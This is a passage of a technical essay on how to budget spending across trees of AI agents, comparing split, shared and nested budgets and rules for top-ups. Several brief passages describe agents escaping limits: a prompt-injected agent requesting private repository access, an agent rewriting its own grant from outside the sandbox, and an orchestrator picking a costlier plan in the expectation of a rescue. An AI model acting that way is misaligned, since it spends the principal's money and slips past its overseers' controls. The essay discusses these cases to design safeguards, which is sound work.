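The best division is the one where an extra dollar would achieve the same gain in every phase that gets money. If it would achieve more in one phase than in another, moving a dollar to the first would improve the result. Economists call this common gain the shadow price of the budget. ZEBRA finds it by trial, picking a price and calculating how much to give each phase before the gain from an extra dollar falls below that price. If the total is more than the budget, ZEBRA raises the price, and if it is less, ZEBRA lowers it.

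For example, suppose the orchestrator has $12 for model charges on two jobs that matter equally. The first $1 spent comparing menus gets that job halfway to its best result, and each further dollar covers half of the remaining distance. Reviewing the hire terms follows the same pattern, but each step takes $4. The best split is $4 for the menus and $8 for the hire terms, which brings them to about 94% and 75% of their potential. At that split, extra money would improve either job at a rate of about four percentage points per dollar. Splitting the money equally would bring the menus to 98% but the hire terms to only 65%. If the budget were $2 or less, all of it should go to the menus.

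This version adds the phases' contributions. A second version multiplies them, which suits work where one poor phase spoils the whole result. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the same search also solves the second version.

### How well ZEBRA works

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested both versions of ZEBRA on 150 programming problems, with 15 runs for each setting. They measured how much the system used on each problem without a limit, then set the budget at half that amount. With the better version of ZEBRA, the system kept 94.4% of the score it got without a limit. When a model divided the same budget directly, it kept 88.1%. With the budget set at 80% of unlimited use, the figures were 98.1% and 94.3%.

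The model that divided the money directly used almost the same split however hard the problem was, with about half going to refining the program. At the half-cost budget, ZEBRA gave refining 30 to 45% on easy problems and 60 to 66% on harder ones. ZEBRA also left less of the budget in phases that couldn't use it, 20.1% compared with 30.2% for direct division.

When a model received the same fitted curves but chose the division itself, the score fell by about 4 points out of 100, so the calculation mattered as well as the estimates. *AllocBench* (2026) found that leading models could divide a budget well as an abstract exercise but failed to apply that skill when deciding which reusable tools were worth building.

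Simpler methods can come close to ZEBRA. Dividing the budget according to how much each phase used in earlier runs without a limit matched one version of ZEBRA and scored about one point below the other. A team that runs the same kind of task every day already has those figures. Equal shares scored 5 to 6 points below ZEBRA's multiplying version on the programming problems, but matched ZEBRA on a question-answering system with three phases of similar importance.

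ZEBRA's estimates also cost money. When the budget was 50% of the unlimited cost, the call that produces them cost about a third as much as the budget, and the main results don't deduct it. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen paid for the call from the same budget, ZEBRA kept its advantage at 80% of the unlimited cost, but at 50% its advantage on the question-answering task was no longer statistically significant. These budgets were very small, around a cent per programming problem, and the cost of the estimates would matter less for a $120 task.

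The larger gap between these tests and an agent tree is that ZEBRA divides the money once, among phases a developer fixed in advance. An orchestrator that creates its sub-agents during the run would need new estimates each time it launched one. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also tried redividing the remaining money partway through, but it didn't improve the results.

### Two tests of agent contracts

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on a chain of three agents that shared 100,000 tokens to research a topic, analyse the findings and write a report. Across 50 topics, the agents' allowances never added up to more than the total. That is reassuring about the code, but to be expected, since the software checked the sum every time it handed out allowances.

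In one run, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system stopped it. The allowances complied with the rule, but the agent could still exceed its own because the system counts a model call's tokens only after the call ends. If the allowances had added up to the full 100,000 tokens and the other two agents had used all of theirs, the chain would have used 116,000.

Report quality varied much less with contracts, but most of that difference came from one disastrous run without them. When Ye and Tan excluded that run, the variance without contracts was only 1.4 times the variance with them.

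In their other relevant test, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. The pair had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision with a contract, and no token limit and up to six rounds without one. Contracts cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The pair solved 52.9% of the problems with a contract and 60.0% without, a difference of five problems. That difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test with only 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

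The average run with a contract used only about 7% of its 50,000-token limit, so the limit itself probably caused little of the saving. The contracts also halved the maximum number of rounds and let the agents see how much of their budget was left. Either change could explain much of the result, and the experiment didn't test them separately.

### Whether agents make good use of larger budgets

A sub-agent with a large budget doesn't necessarily use all of it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent on hard web-research questions, with a limit on how often it could use each tool. The agent answered 10.3% of questions correctly with 10 calls per tool, 10.5% with 30, and 12.6% with 100, but it made only 14 searches on average even when it had 100 available. When the software showed the agent its remaining budget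 after each call, it answered 12.8% correctly with a limit of 10 calls per tool. Showing a sub-agent its remaining budget can therefore help as much as giving it a budget ten times larger.

Newer models gain more from large budgets, at least when the software keeps them working. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that gave models released up to April 2026 far more tokens than usual. In most of the tests, the software invited the agent to improve its answer or try another approach after each submission. Gains were substantial in cybersecurity, mathematics and some other areas, and smaller elsewhere. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets.

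*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in November with budgets of 12 or 24 hours. Six models worked on making AI software faster or more efficient, and 135 of the 150 runs improved their best result in the second half of their time. Here too, the software running the agents prompted them to continue when they tried to stop early.

These runs also show a risk in taking money back from a sub-agent that seems stuck. In 51 of the 150, the agent set a new best score after spending at least a quarter of its budget without improvement. One agent made no progress for almost seven hours and then raised its score from 6.05 to 8.58.

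Each further gain in success tends to take more tokens than the last. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. If going from one to two million tokens adds five percentage points, the next five points take another two million and the five after that take four million. On long office-style computer tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that an extra point of success took roughly ten times as many tokens near the top of the agents' range. It also found that GPT-5.5 was the better choice with few tokens, while Claude Opus 4.8 was better when cost didn't matter.

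Diminishing returns favour spreading a budget across several sub-agents, as in the menu example, but only if each gets enough to finish its part. About 8% of AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. Ten sub-agents with 5 million tokens each, all attempting the whole task separately, would have failed on every one of these tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones using the same total budget. The shorter attempts worked best on questions the model could answer without tools, and worst on tasks where the agent builds on its earlier work, such as changing a program. On such tasks, an orchestrator may do better to give one sub-agent enough to finish than to divide the same budget among several attempts.

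## Letting the whole tree spend from one shared budget

With a split budget, the travel agent couldn't buy $30 train tickets even though the venue agent was holding money it didn't need. A shared budget avoids this because every agent spends from one balance as costs arise.

### How a shared balance works

The system keeps the balance in a ledger, a record of charges that the agents can't edit. In the running example, the balance starts at $120.

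1. An agent asks to do something that costs money, such as call a model or pay a deposit.
2. The system compares the cost with the balance and refuses the request if the balance is too small.
3. Otherwise, the agent goes ahead and the system deducts the cost.
4. When the balance reaches zero, every agent in the tree has to stop, because none of them can pay for another model call.

Launching a sub-agent doesn't change the balance, because the new agent spends from the same $120 as its parent. The limit therefore holds at any fan-out and depth, even if an orchestrator launches nine travel agents one after another. Extra agents only use up the money sooner. If each agent spends $6 an hour, $120 lasts one agent 20 hours and ten agents two hours.

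All of this assumes that the software checks and deducts each charge in time. Many products deduct a model call's cost only after the call ends, so the tree can overspend its budget somewhat (a later section covers this).

### Shared budgets in Docker, Codex and Claude

Docker's *Budget* describes how to limit spending by agents in Docker's tool for building and running them. A developer can set one budget for the whole run, create named budgets for particular agents, or do both. Agents that list the same named budget share it, "not a copy each". In Docker's example, a main agent and a researcher both list a budget called `shell-work`, so together they can spend no more than $0.03.

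Docker argues that if each agent had its own copy of the budget, the limit would fail on the runs that most need it, those that launch many sub-agents. Developers can still create separate budgets by giving them different names, and a budget for the whole run applies on top of these.

Codex has a shared ledger that counts tokens rather than dollars. OpenAI added it in June 2026, and the code change that defines its settings is rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*. Each model call takes a weighted number of tokens from the ledger:

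```
charge = output tokens × output weight
       + input tokens × input weight
```

Both weights are 1.0 by default. The sample settings weight input at 0.1, because providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes. Vaughan lists 0.1 as the default, which contradicts OpenAI's text.

The weights greatly affect how long a budget lasts. A call that reads 100,000 new tokens and writes 2,000 takes 102,000 from the ledger at the default weights, and 12,000 with an input weight of 0.1. A limit of 500,000 would run out after about five such calls in the first case and about 42 in the second. A developer who copies a limit from someone else's settings therefore needs to copy the weights too. According to *Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026), the budget is off by default.

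The same pair of weights applies to every model in a run, so a million output tokens use the same amount of the shared budget whether they come from GPT-5.6 Sol or the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. Giving work to sub-agents on a cheaper model therefore saves money but doesn't make the token budget last longer.

Codex also tells the agents how much is left. In rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] rollout budget implementation (2/N)*, each agent's first request includes the current balance. Agents then get a reminder whenever the whole tree has used another 10% of the limit, unless the developer sets a different interval. According to Vaughan, a later version lets developers choose the balances that trigger a reminder, such as 100,000 and 10,000 tokens. Once the budget is spent, each agent stops the next time Codex records its usage, as described in rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] abort turns when rollout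 budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*.

Anthropic has two versions of a shared budget. One is the cap on a whole query's cost in the Claude Agent SDK, the toolkit described earlier. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives its default as "No limit". When a query reaches its cap, the harness refuses to launch more sub-agents and stops any that are still running in the background. (This requires version 2.1.217 or later of Claude Code, which the toolkit includes.)

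Claude Managed Agents, which runs agents on Anthropic's own servers, instead pauses the work when a session reaches its budget. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes one budget for all the agents in a session, with no separate limits for individual agents. The agents resume when the developer raises or removes the budget. Developers can't add a budget to a session that was created without one.

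| | What the budget counts | Default | When the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's agent tool | Dollars, tokens or working time | No limit | The whole run stops |
| Codex | Weighted tokens | Off | Each agent stops at its next charge |
| Claude Agent SDK | Estimated dollars | No limit | Launches fail and background sub-agents stop |
| Claude Managed Agents | Dollars at list prices | No limit | All agents pause |

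So in all four, a tree has no limit on its total until a developer sets one.

### What a shared ledger can miss

A shared budget limits only the costs recorded in its ledger. The four products count model usage, and Claude Managed Agents also counts web searches and running time. None of them would record a $70 deposit on a room. If a user's $120 also has to cover purchases, the user needs either a ledger that counts both usage and purchases or a separate limit for each.

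A sub-agent can also use a model whose price the software doesn't have. Docker's tool treats such a model as free when it checks a dollar limit, though it shows a warning and still counts the tokens. Claude Managed Agents won't create a session with a budget if any agent in it uses a model without a list price. The second approach is safer for a principal who relies on the dollar limit, but it rules out some models.

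Products count running time differently. Docker adds up the time that each agent spends working, so five agents running in parallel would use up a 15-minute limit in three minutes. Claude Managed Agents counts overlapping work only once when it charges for a session's running time. Five agents working in parallel for three minutes would add three minutes of running time to the bill, although the tokens used by all five would still be charged.

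The principal also needs to know what counts as one run. Docker's limit covers every message in a session, but restarting the server resets the count. In the Claude Agent SDK, the cap covers a single call to the toolkit. Anthropic warns that when a session is resumed, earlier spending doesn't count towards the cap, and that the `/clear` command resets the budget.

Claude Managed Agents also lets developers create a deployment, which can start many sessions. Each session gets its own copy of the deployment's budget, which the agents in that session share. A deployment with a $20 budget could therefore spend about $1,000 across 50 sessions.

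### When one agent spends most of the money

A shared budget protects the principal's total but doesn't protect the agents from each other. Suppose the venue agent finds an attractive room for $90 and books it immediately. Leaving model charges aside, the ledger might look like this:

```
                               cost    balance
start                                     $120
venue agent books a room        $90        $30
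travel agent buys tickets       $30         $0
catering agent orders lunch     $36    refused
```

The tree has stayed within $120, but the event has no lunch. The orchestrator can't even pay for the model call it needs to report the problem. If the catering agent had bought a cheaper lunch for $20 first, the travel agent would have had only $10 left for tickets.

Computer scientists call it starvation when one part of a system can't continue because others have taken a resource it needs. The split budget in the previous section would have prevented this, because the venue agent couldn't have booked the room with its $54 allowance.

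Starvation can happen without any large purchase. If the venue agent launches eight sub-agents and the travel agent works alone, the venue branch will probably run up model charges several times faster. The busiest branch then gets most of the money, whether or not its work matters most.

Showing agents the balance may help, but they still won't know how much the others need. A travel agent that sees $30 left can't tell whether the caterer has already taken an order. In the study by Liu and colleagues described earlier, agents did better when they could see their remaining budget, but each had a budget to itself. When agents share a budget, the same balance could lead one to economize and another to buy what it needs before the money runs out.

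The orchestrator could require approval for every purchase, or have the sub-agents buy things in order of importance. Either would slow down work that the sub-agents were supposed to do in parallel. A simpler precaution is to reserve a few dollars that only the orchestrator can spend, so that it can at least write a final report.

### Nested ceilings

A system can also keep one shared budget while capping what each sub-agent and everything below it may spend. The parent doesn't set those amounts aside, so the caps can add up to more than the shared budget.

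Say the orchestrator sets ceilings of $50 for the venue, $40 for catering and $35 for travel, and limits its own spending to $12. These limits add up to $137, but the tree can't spend more than $120. The system refuses the $90 room because it exceeds the venue agent's ceiling. If the venue costs $35, catering $36 and the train tickets $30, all three purchases go through, including the tickets that the travel agent couldn't afford with a split budget.

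The same rule applies at every level. Before approving a payment, the system checks it against the agent's own ceiling, its parent's, and so on up to the total for the whole tree. It then records each approved payment against all of these limits.

For example, the venue agent might give its room-search and hire-terms sub-agents ceilings of $35 each. If the hire-terms agent has already spent $20, the venue branch has only $30 of its $50 left. The room-search agent then can't book a $35 room, even though the price is within its own ceiling and the tree's balance.

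Ceilings that add up to more than the total leave some risk of starvation. The least an agent can count on is what remains if every other agent reaches its ceiling:

```
guaranteed amount = total budget − everyone else's ceilings
```

If the result is negative, the agent has no guarantee. In the example, the travel agent can count on $120 − $12 − $50 − $40 = $18. That happens to equal its split allowance, but it can now spend up to $35 if the other agents leave enough.

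| | Most the venue agent can spend | Most the travel agent can spend | Guaranteed to the travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split budget | $54 | $18 | $18 |
| Nested ceilings | $50 | $35 | $18 |
| Shared budget without ceilings | $120 | $120 | $0 |

The extra room for travel lowers the venue agent's guaranteed amount from $54 to $33 and the catering agent's from $36 to $23. If the ceilings add up to exactly $120, every agent can count on its full ceiling, as with a split budget. If every ceiling is $120, the result is an ordinary shared budget. A developer can therefore choose how much certainty to give up for flexibility by raising or lowering the ceilings.

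The principal can also reserve money for something essential. If the train tickets matter most, the orchestrator can set aside $30 for them and let the other agents share $90. Then another agent can't spend the travel agent's ticket money on an expensive lunch.

### Ceilings in current products

Docker's tool can express the ceilings in this example because it can combine a named budget for each agent with a budget for the whole run. The named budgets keep one agent from spending everyone's money, but exhausting any budget stops the whole run. If the venue agent goes past its $50, the catering and travel agents stop too, even if the tree has plenty of money left.

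With the Claude Agent SDK, a developer can build a rough version that avoids this by combining the cap on the query's cost with the turn limits described earlier. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent that reaches its turn limit returns its unfinished work to its parent, labeled as partial. The parent can then decide what to do next. However, the cost of a turn varies widely, so this doesn't give each sub-agent a definite dollar limit.

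### AESP's two records

Most of these products limit model charges, but *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that limits what agents pay from cryptocurrency wallets. Agents can't sign payments themselves and must submit each one to a separate program, which signs it only if the principal's rules allow it.

When a parent gets a sub-agent, AESP reserves the sub-agent's limit out of the parent's remaining budget. When the sub-agent spends money, AESP also debits the payment from the parent's budget. Wang concludes that an agent and everything below it can never spend more than the top agent's limit.

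Each debit has to use up part of the reservation, or the parent's balance will be wrong. If a parent with $120 reserves $40 for a travel agent and the travel agent spends $30, the parent's record should show $30 spent, $10 still reserved and $80 free. A program that deducted both the full reservation and the payment would show only $50 free. This error wouldn't let the tree overspend, but it would leave $30 of the principal's money unusable.

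Like a split budget, AESP prevents the sub-agents' limits from adding up to more than the parent has left, which makes it stricter than nested ceilings. The debit adds a permanent record at the parent, so a replacement for a finished sub-agent can't spend the same money again. The parent's daily, weekly and monthly limits also include its sub-agents' spending.

In AESP, the principal has to sign a certificate and a set of rules for each new sub-agent, and the tree can have at most five levels by default. Signing for each one gives the principal close control over which agents can spend money, but would be slow for an orchestrator that launches dozens of agents for one task. A team might use AESP for the few agents that make purchases and a simpler ledger for the rest.

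AESP also keeps a separate limit for each currency and doesn't convert between them, so the principal has to add up an agent's limits to know the total at risk. The guarantee fails completely if an agent can reach the signing keys without going through the program. Wang supports the design with open-source code, 208 software tests and a plan for measuring its security and speed. These are weaker evidence than results from agents spending real money.

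### How operating systems handle the same problem

Operating system designers faced a similar choice long before AI agents. A running program, or process, can start child processes, which can start more. Unix lets a user limit how many seconds of processor time a process may use. A child process inherits the limit, but its count starts at zero. A process with a 60-second limit that starts nine children can therefore use ten minutes in total, counting the children's time. Giving each sub-agent a fresh budget multiplies the total in the same way.

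Some Unix limits are shared, such as the limit on the number of processes, which counts all the processes that belong to a user. But the limits on processor time and memory apply to each process separately, so they can't cap what a whole tree of processes uses.

Linux control groups, which engineers at Google began developing in 2006, put the limit on a group of processes instead. A new process starts in its parent's group, and the memory and processor time it uses count towards that group's limit. Groups can contain smaller groups, and none can exceed the limit of a group above it.

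*Control Group v2*, the Linux kernel's guide to the current version of control groups, distinguishes limits from allocations. A limit is the most a group may use, and the limits of several groups can add up to more than their parent group has. An allocation gives a group exclusive use of a fixed amount, so allocations can't add up to more than is available. On a computer with 12 gigabytes of memory, three groups could each have a limit of 6 gigabytes, but they couldn't each have an allocation of 6.

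For agents, a limit corresponds to a nested ceiling, and an allocation corresponds to a split budget. The guide also describes protections, which reserve some of a resource for one group while other groups compete for the rest. The $30 set aside for train tickets works the same way.

The comparison works less well for money, because a process releases its memory when it finishes. If one group uses a lot of memory, the others can often continue once it is done. When the venue agent spends $50, that money is gone, so ceilings that add up to far more than the total are riskier for agents than for processes. Control groups also limit processor time as a rate, such as half a processor, and don't cap a group's lifetime use, so a developer can't turn them directly into a $120 limit.

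They do offer a better model for what should happen at a limit. When a group runs out of memory, Linux normally ends a process inside that group and lets the other groups continue. An agent system with nested ceilings should similarly be able to stop the venue agent without stopping catering or travel.

### When to share, split or set ceilings

A shared budget without ceilings works best when nobody can predict which part of a task will need the most money, and when the parts can still produce useful results with less. If ten agents search different databases for venues and one uses half the budget, the user still gets a list of venues from the others. Sharing also suits tasks where each charge is small compared with the balance, because a person or the orchestrator has time to notice a problem before one agent spends everything.

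Splitting the budget is better when every part has to succeed and someone can estimate the costs. An event needs a room, food and transport, and a better room doesn't make up for missing transport. Splitting also works when the agents can't use the same ledger, for example because different companies run them. The principal can give each agent a prepaid card with a fixed amount, which works without tracking what the other agents have spent.

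Nested ceilings suit tasks where costs are uncertain but a reasonable maximum is easy to name. They need a ledger that records each charge at every level, and software that can stop one branch without stopping the others. For the team event, it is probably best to reserve money for the train tickets and the orchestrator's final report, and let the other agents share the rest with a ceiling on each.

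## When a sub-agent may be given new money

Splits, shared budgets and ceilings all divide a total that someone fixed before the work began. The best argument for fresh budgets is that this total was a guess. The user approved $120 before the orchestrator had looked up any rooms or trains, and the orchestrator may then discover jobs that nobody budgeted for. A fresh budget gives each new job what such jobs usually cost. It takes nothing from agents that are doing well, and one branch's overspending can't stop another from finishing.

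Some of these advantages require new money. Others are available within the original total.

### Separate tasks with separate funds

Suppose the user also asks the orchestrator to compare office-cleaning firms and approves $50 for that. The agent that does the comparison should get a new $50, because the user has agreed to spend $170 in all and taking the money from the $120 would leave the event short. In effect there are two agent trees, each with its own limit, even if one program runs both.

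The orchestrator can't get the same result by calling catering a separate task, because nobody has approved another $120 for catering. Work can have its own funds if the principal commissioned it, but anything the orchestrator creates as part of an existing task has to come out of that task's budget.

Standing instructions are harder to classify. A company might let its agents spend up to $50 on each customer complaint. Each complaint then justifies a new budget, but the company has approved only an amount per complaint, not a total. That is reasonable when only customers can open complaints. If an agent can open them too, it can increase its own budget, so the company also needs a limit on total spending.

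### Costs that nobody can predict

Estimates of what an agent will spend are poor. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs on the same problem differed 30-fold. The models' advance estimates of their token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were systematically too low. Human experts' estimates of how long a problem would take were also only a rough guide to token use. About 7% of the problems they expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

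An orchestrator that gives each sub-agent its estimated cost will therefore often give the wrong amount. The total may still be right, because some sub-agents will need less than expected. Suppose nine sub-agents each cost $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $6, and their costs are independent. Giving each one a margin of one standard deviation takes 9 × $16 = $144. If they share the money, the standard deviation of the total is $6 × √9 = $18, so a margin of one standard deviation takes $90 + $18 = $108. A shared budget, or ceilings with a reserve, can therefore cover these errors with less money than giving each sub-agent a generous fresh budget.

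Pooling doesn't help when all the estimates are too low, which is the error Bai and colleagues found. If each of the nine sub-agents really costs $15 on average, the task will cost about $135 however the orchestrator divides the money. Someone then has to reduce the task or increase the total budget.

That decision is easier partway through a run. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical method for forecasting an agent's token use and tests it on four sets of tasks with six models. For GPT-5.4 on software problems, the method's average error was 144,000 tokens before the run started and 80,000 once it could use data from completed model calls. Its error was on average slightly higher than the best alternative method's before the start, but 28% lower after completed calls. In a replay of recorded runs, setting budgets from these forecasts used 21% fewer tokens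 than a fixed budget that let the same share of runs finish. A principal could therefore approve a modest budget at first and decide on any increase once there is some spending to measure.

### Runaway agents and unfinished work

Giving the catering agent a new budget protects it from a venue agent that spends too much. Splitting the existing budget or capping the venue agent's spending gives the same protection without raising the total. The risk that one agent will overspend is therefore not a reason to provide new money.

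The risk of wasting unfinished work is a better reason to give a sub-agent new money. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto et al., 2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent has 5 million tokens and ten hours to answer the same question about millions of items, such as whether a text is AI-generated. The harness ends the run when either budget runs out, and every missing answer counts as an uninformative guess. An agent stopped just before it saves its answers therefore scores the same as one that did nothing. On the AI-text task, runs by GPT-5.6 Sol cost $11.65 on average and scored 0.500, the same as uninformative guesses.

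Agents can avoid much of this waste within the original budget. An agent can save a rough answer early and improve it later, and an orchestrator can keep a reserve for finishing. For the event, the orchestrator can check the price of transport before it pays a deposit on a room. But prices can still rise after the deposit, and the reserve may be too small. A little new money can then keep a lot of work from being wasted, if someone with the authority to spend it agrees.

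### Who may create new money

A parent agent may give a sub-agent money only from what remains in its own budget. Any increase in the total budget for the whole tree of agents has to come from someone with authority over the larger total.

If the travel agent runs short of money, it asks its parent, the orchestrator, which can give it some from its reserve without changing the total budget. If the reserve is too small, the request goes to the user. Suppose the user may spend up to $130 on the event without a manager's approval. A top-up of $22 is far below that limit, but it would raise the event's total to $142, so the manager has to decide. If the limit applied to each top-up separately, the user could approve any sum in small pieces.

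Three published designs apply this rule in different ways. In L3M, the Amazon system described earlier, Eisenach and colleagues protect an agent's permissions the same way they protect its balance, so the agent can grant permissions to its children but never to itself. The human's grant is the root of the tree, and no agent can write it. A human can change a grant by editing a file.

The proof that permissions never grow down the tree stops applying once a human issues a new grant, because nothing limits what the human may give. An agent with L3M's broadest permission can also run commands outside the sandbox, and one such command could rewrite the agent's own grant, with only the review of that command to prevent it.

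*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a general architecture for systems of agents. It includes the conservation rule and requires the software to update the accounts in one indivisible step, so that the same money can't be allocated to two launches. When an agent needs broader authority, the system must get a new grant from an independent authority "rather than pretending the parent delegated it". The part of the system that runs the agents can report that a budget is too small but can't raise it. The paper is a specification and gives no test results.

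EvoTrias, a system in which coding agents repeatedly improve a program, limits the number of tasks instead. Its control software creates task identifiers up to a fixed total (Ai, Liu et al., 2026, *Where Autonomy Belongs*). Each new sub-agent automatically receives the next identifier and can't choose its own. Sub-agents launched after the identifiers run out get no task. A failed task still uses up its identifier, so the orchestrator can't replace failed tasks indefinitely.

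The pool doesn't limit dollar spending, though. In the tests, each of 50 slots allowed a first attempt and up to two repairs, so a run could evaluate between 50 and 150 programs. The average full run cost $41.37, but a principal who wanted to guarantee that a run cost no more than that would need a separate spending limit.

### What a top-up request should contain

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) offers a useful model for top-ups, although its proposal concerns permissions, not dollars. An agent starts with few permissions and uses up a budget as it temporarily acquires more. If the budget can't cover a request, the agent's owner decides whether to add credit. The system logs the top-up, and the agent can spend it only on what the owner approved, in the same session and task. Any unused credit expires.

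For the team event, a request along these lines might look like this:

```
spent so far     $104 of $120
                 (room $50, lunch $40, model charges $14)
request          $22, for train tickets only
reason           tickets cost $36; $14 is available
                 after keeping $2 to finish the work
if refused       no train; cancelling lunch returns $40,
                 but the room deposit is not refundable
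cheaper option   coach for $14, 40 minutes slower
earlier top-ups  none
who decides      the manager, because the total would be $142
expires          Friday, or when the agent buys the tickets
```

The $64 spent on the room and model charges is gone whatever the manager decides, so it isn't a reason to approve the request. The coach would save the event within the original budget, so the manager is deciding whether a journey 40 minutes shorter is worth $22. A message such as "Budget exhausted. Add $22?" would have left out that choice.

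The spending figures should come from the ledger. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation from facts the system holds, because a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could control what the agent says. Agents are also likely to make honest mistakes, because the models that Lin and colleagues tested typically recognized failure only in the last fifth of the budget. On search questions, three of the five models almost never flagged a run that was going to fail, though those runs lasted only about two to four turns. The harness should therefore raise the question of new money at a fixed point, such as when 75% of the budget is spent, while enough remains to change the plan.

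The person deciding also needs some evidence that more money will help. In Bai and colleagues' study, accuracy stopped improving at moderate cost, and the most expensive runs often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. The newer models in AISI's tests gained more from large budgets, so this pattern may not hold for long tasks today. But agents can fail to buy what they need. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 questions that required an expensive research tool. Even when its budget was twice the cost of the necessary steps, it used the tool on only 3 of 115 questions. On easier questions that needed only cheap evidence, a larger budget raised Gemini's use of the expensive tool from 1% to 19% of questions. A request for a specific purchase, such as train tickets, is much easier to judge than a request for more time to think.

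In Sikaroudi's Python library Concordat, a model can request certain steps, but only an approver can accept or reject them. The developer supplies the approver as code, which can ask a person to decide. If the code accepts every request, the model gets a new budget each time it makes one.

People can also approve too readily. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company whose users accepted 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but a person who approves nearly everything provides little protection. Combining requests can make a problem easier to see. In their example, a hijacked agent that is supposed to be summarizing a public issue list asks for access to 22 private repositories, and the owner sees one request instead of 22. Likewise, if five sub-agents each request another $10, the owner should see one request for $50.

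Docker's agent tool makes raising a budget a more deliberate decision. When a run reaches its budget, the tool reports the limit and stops without offering to continue, so the developer has to edit the configuration to raise it. This suits a limit that should rarely change, but it would be a nuisance for tasks whose budgets often need small adjustments.

Sharma and Shah recommend recording who approved a request, what authority they had, what information they saw, when they decided and what they changed. The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers. It could ask another approver, try a cheaper plan or stop, but it shouldn't treat silence as permission to spend.

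### How expected rescues weaken a limit

Even sensible top-ups can make a budget less effective if everyone expects them. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. The economist János Kornai developed the idea from state-owned firms in socialist economies, where the state often covered firms' losses, so managers had less reason to control costs.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in a 1995 model why a lender may keep rescuing bad projects even though it would have refused them at the start. Their reasoning carries over to the team event. Suppose the finished event is worth $150 to the user, and the orchestrator can choose between two plans:

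| | First payment | Second payment | Total | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple event | $120 | none | $120 | $30 |
| Elaborate event | $120 | $60 | $180 | −$30 |

The user would reject the elaborate event if its full $180 cost were clear at the start, because the event is worth only $150. But once the first $120 is spent, paying another $60 for the event is better than stopping. An orchestrator that predicts this can choose the elaborate plan and disregard the limit. The user would be better off if the orchestrator expected a firm refusal from the start, but after the $120 is spent, refusing means losing the event.

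According to the public finance paper *Two-Instrument Screening under Soft Budget Constraints* (2025), the general result from this literature is that rescues that are efficient when they happen undermine earlier effort and discipline in borrowing.

It is less clear how far this applies to AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't fear an audit, so it lacks one motive people have for saving their budget. But it could still learn to expect rescues. If its developer rewards it only for finishing and always tops up its budget during training, it gains nothing by choosing the cheaper plan. A developer also has less reason to fix a wasteful agent when someone else always pays. The experiments described so far don't measure either effect.

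Some systems increase the budget automatically after failures. *AgentCollab* (2026) describes a small model that does routine steps and hands over to a larger one when it judges that it isn't making progress. The more failures the small model reports in a row, the longer the larger model may work, up to a limit. This directs the expensive model to harder problems, but a small model that wrongly reports failure also triggers more spending. The increase only draws on a reserve if the principal has already approved enough to cover the upper limit; otherwise, each failure can add new money beyond what the principal approved.

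A principal can keep top-ups from becoming routine by limiting them in advance. For example, the user could allow one top-up of at most $30, and only if a price rises after the orchestrator makes its plan. The worst case is then $150, and the elaborate event doesn't qualify for a top-up because its second payment was predictable.

Repeated requests should also become harder to approve. Parkinson and colleagues multiply the cost of each new permission by a factor that depends on earlier requests:

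```
factor = 1 + λ × (sum of 2^(−age / T) over earlier requests)
```

Here age is the time since an earlier request, λ sets how much a recent request adds, and T is the time that effect takes to halve. In the paper's example, the factor rises from 1.16 to 2.97 over eight requests for private repositories. A principal could instead require a more senior person to approve the second top-up, since multiplying the price of a train ticket wouldn't be useful.

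### Increases that nobody approved

A system can follow all of these rules and still create new money by losing count of what the agents have spent. A $120 limit that resets four times allows $600. Resets can happen in several ways:

- **Retries.** The harness relaunches a failed sub-agent with its original allowance. If the travel agent has $18 and the harness allows three attempts, travel can cost $54.
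- **Duplicate requests.** A program sends a task again because it never received a reply, and the server starts a second tree with a second budget. Sharma and Shah suggest giving each request a unique key, so that the server can recognize the duplicate and resume or reject it.
- **Resumed sessions.** A user continues yesterday's conversation, but the budget counts only today's spending. As described earlier, the cost cap in Anthropic's toolkit works this way.
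- **Restarted servers.** Docker's counters return to zero even if the session reloads its old conversation and cost totals, so a user could see yesterday's spending on the screen while the limit ignores it.

Limits that refill deserve the same scrutiny, even though someone chose them deliberately. An agent can spend at most its opening balance, plus the refill rate times the length of the run, plus any top-ups. The permission budget in Parkinson and colleagues' example holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so an agent could use 3,000 units in eight hours. A limit of $120 a day allows $600 for a five-day task.

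To prevent accidental resets, the system should store the spending record outside the running program and attach it to the task the principal approved. Every retry, resumed session and restarted server then loads the same balance. Parkinson and colleagues similarly attach the budget to the chain of authority that starts with the owner. Sub-agents share their parent's budget, and an agent can't open a new session to escape its history. If the system can't read the record after a restart, it should refuse to spend until someone restores it, because the agents may already have spent some of the budget.

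## How dividing a task widens what agents may do

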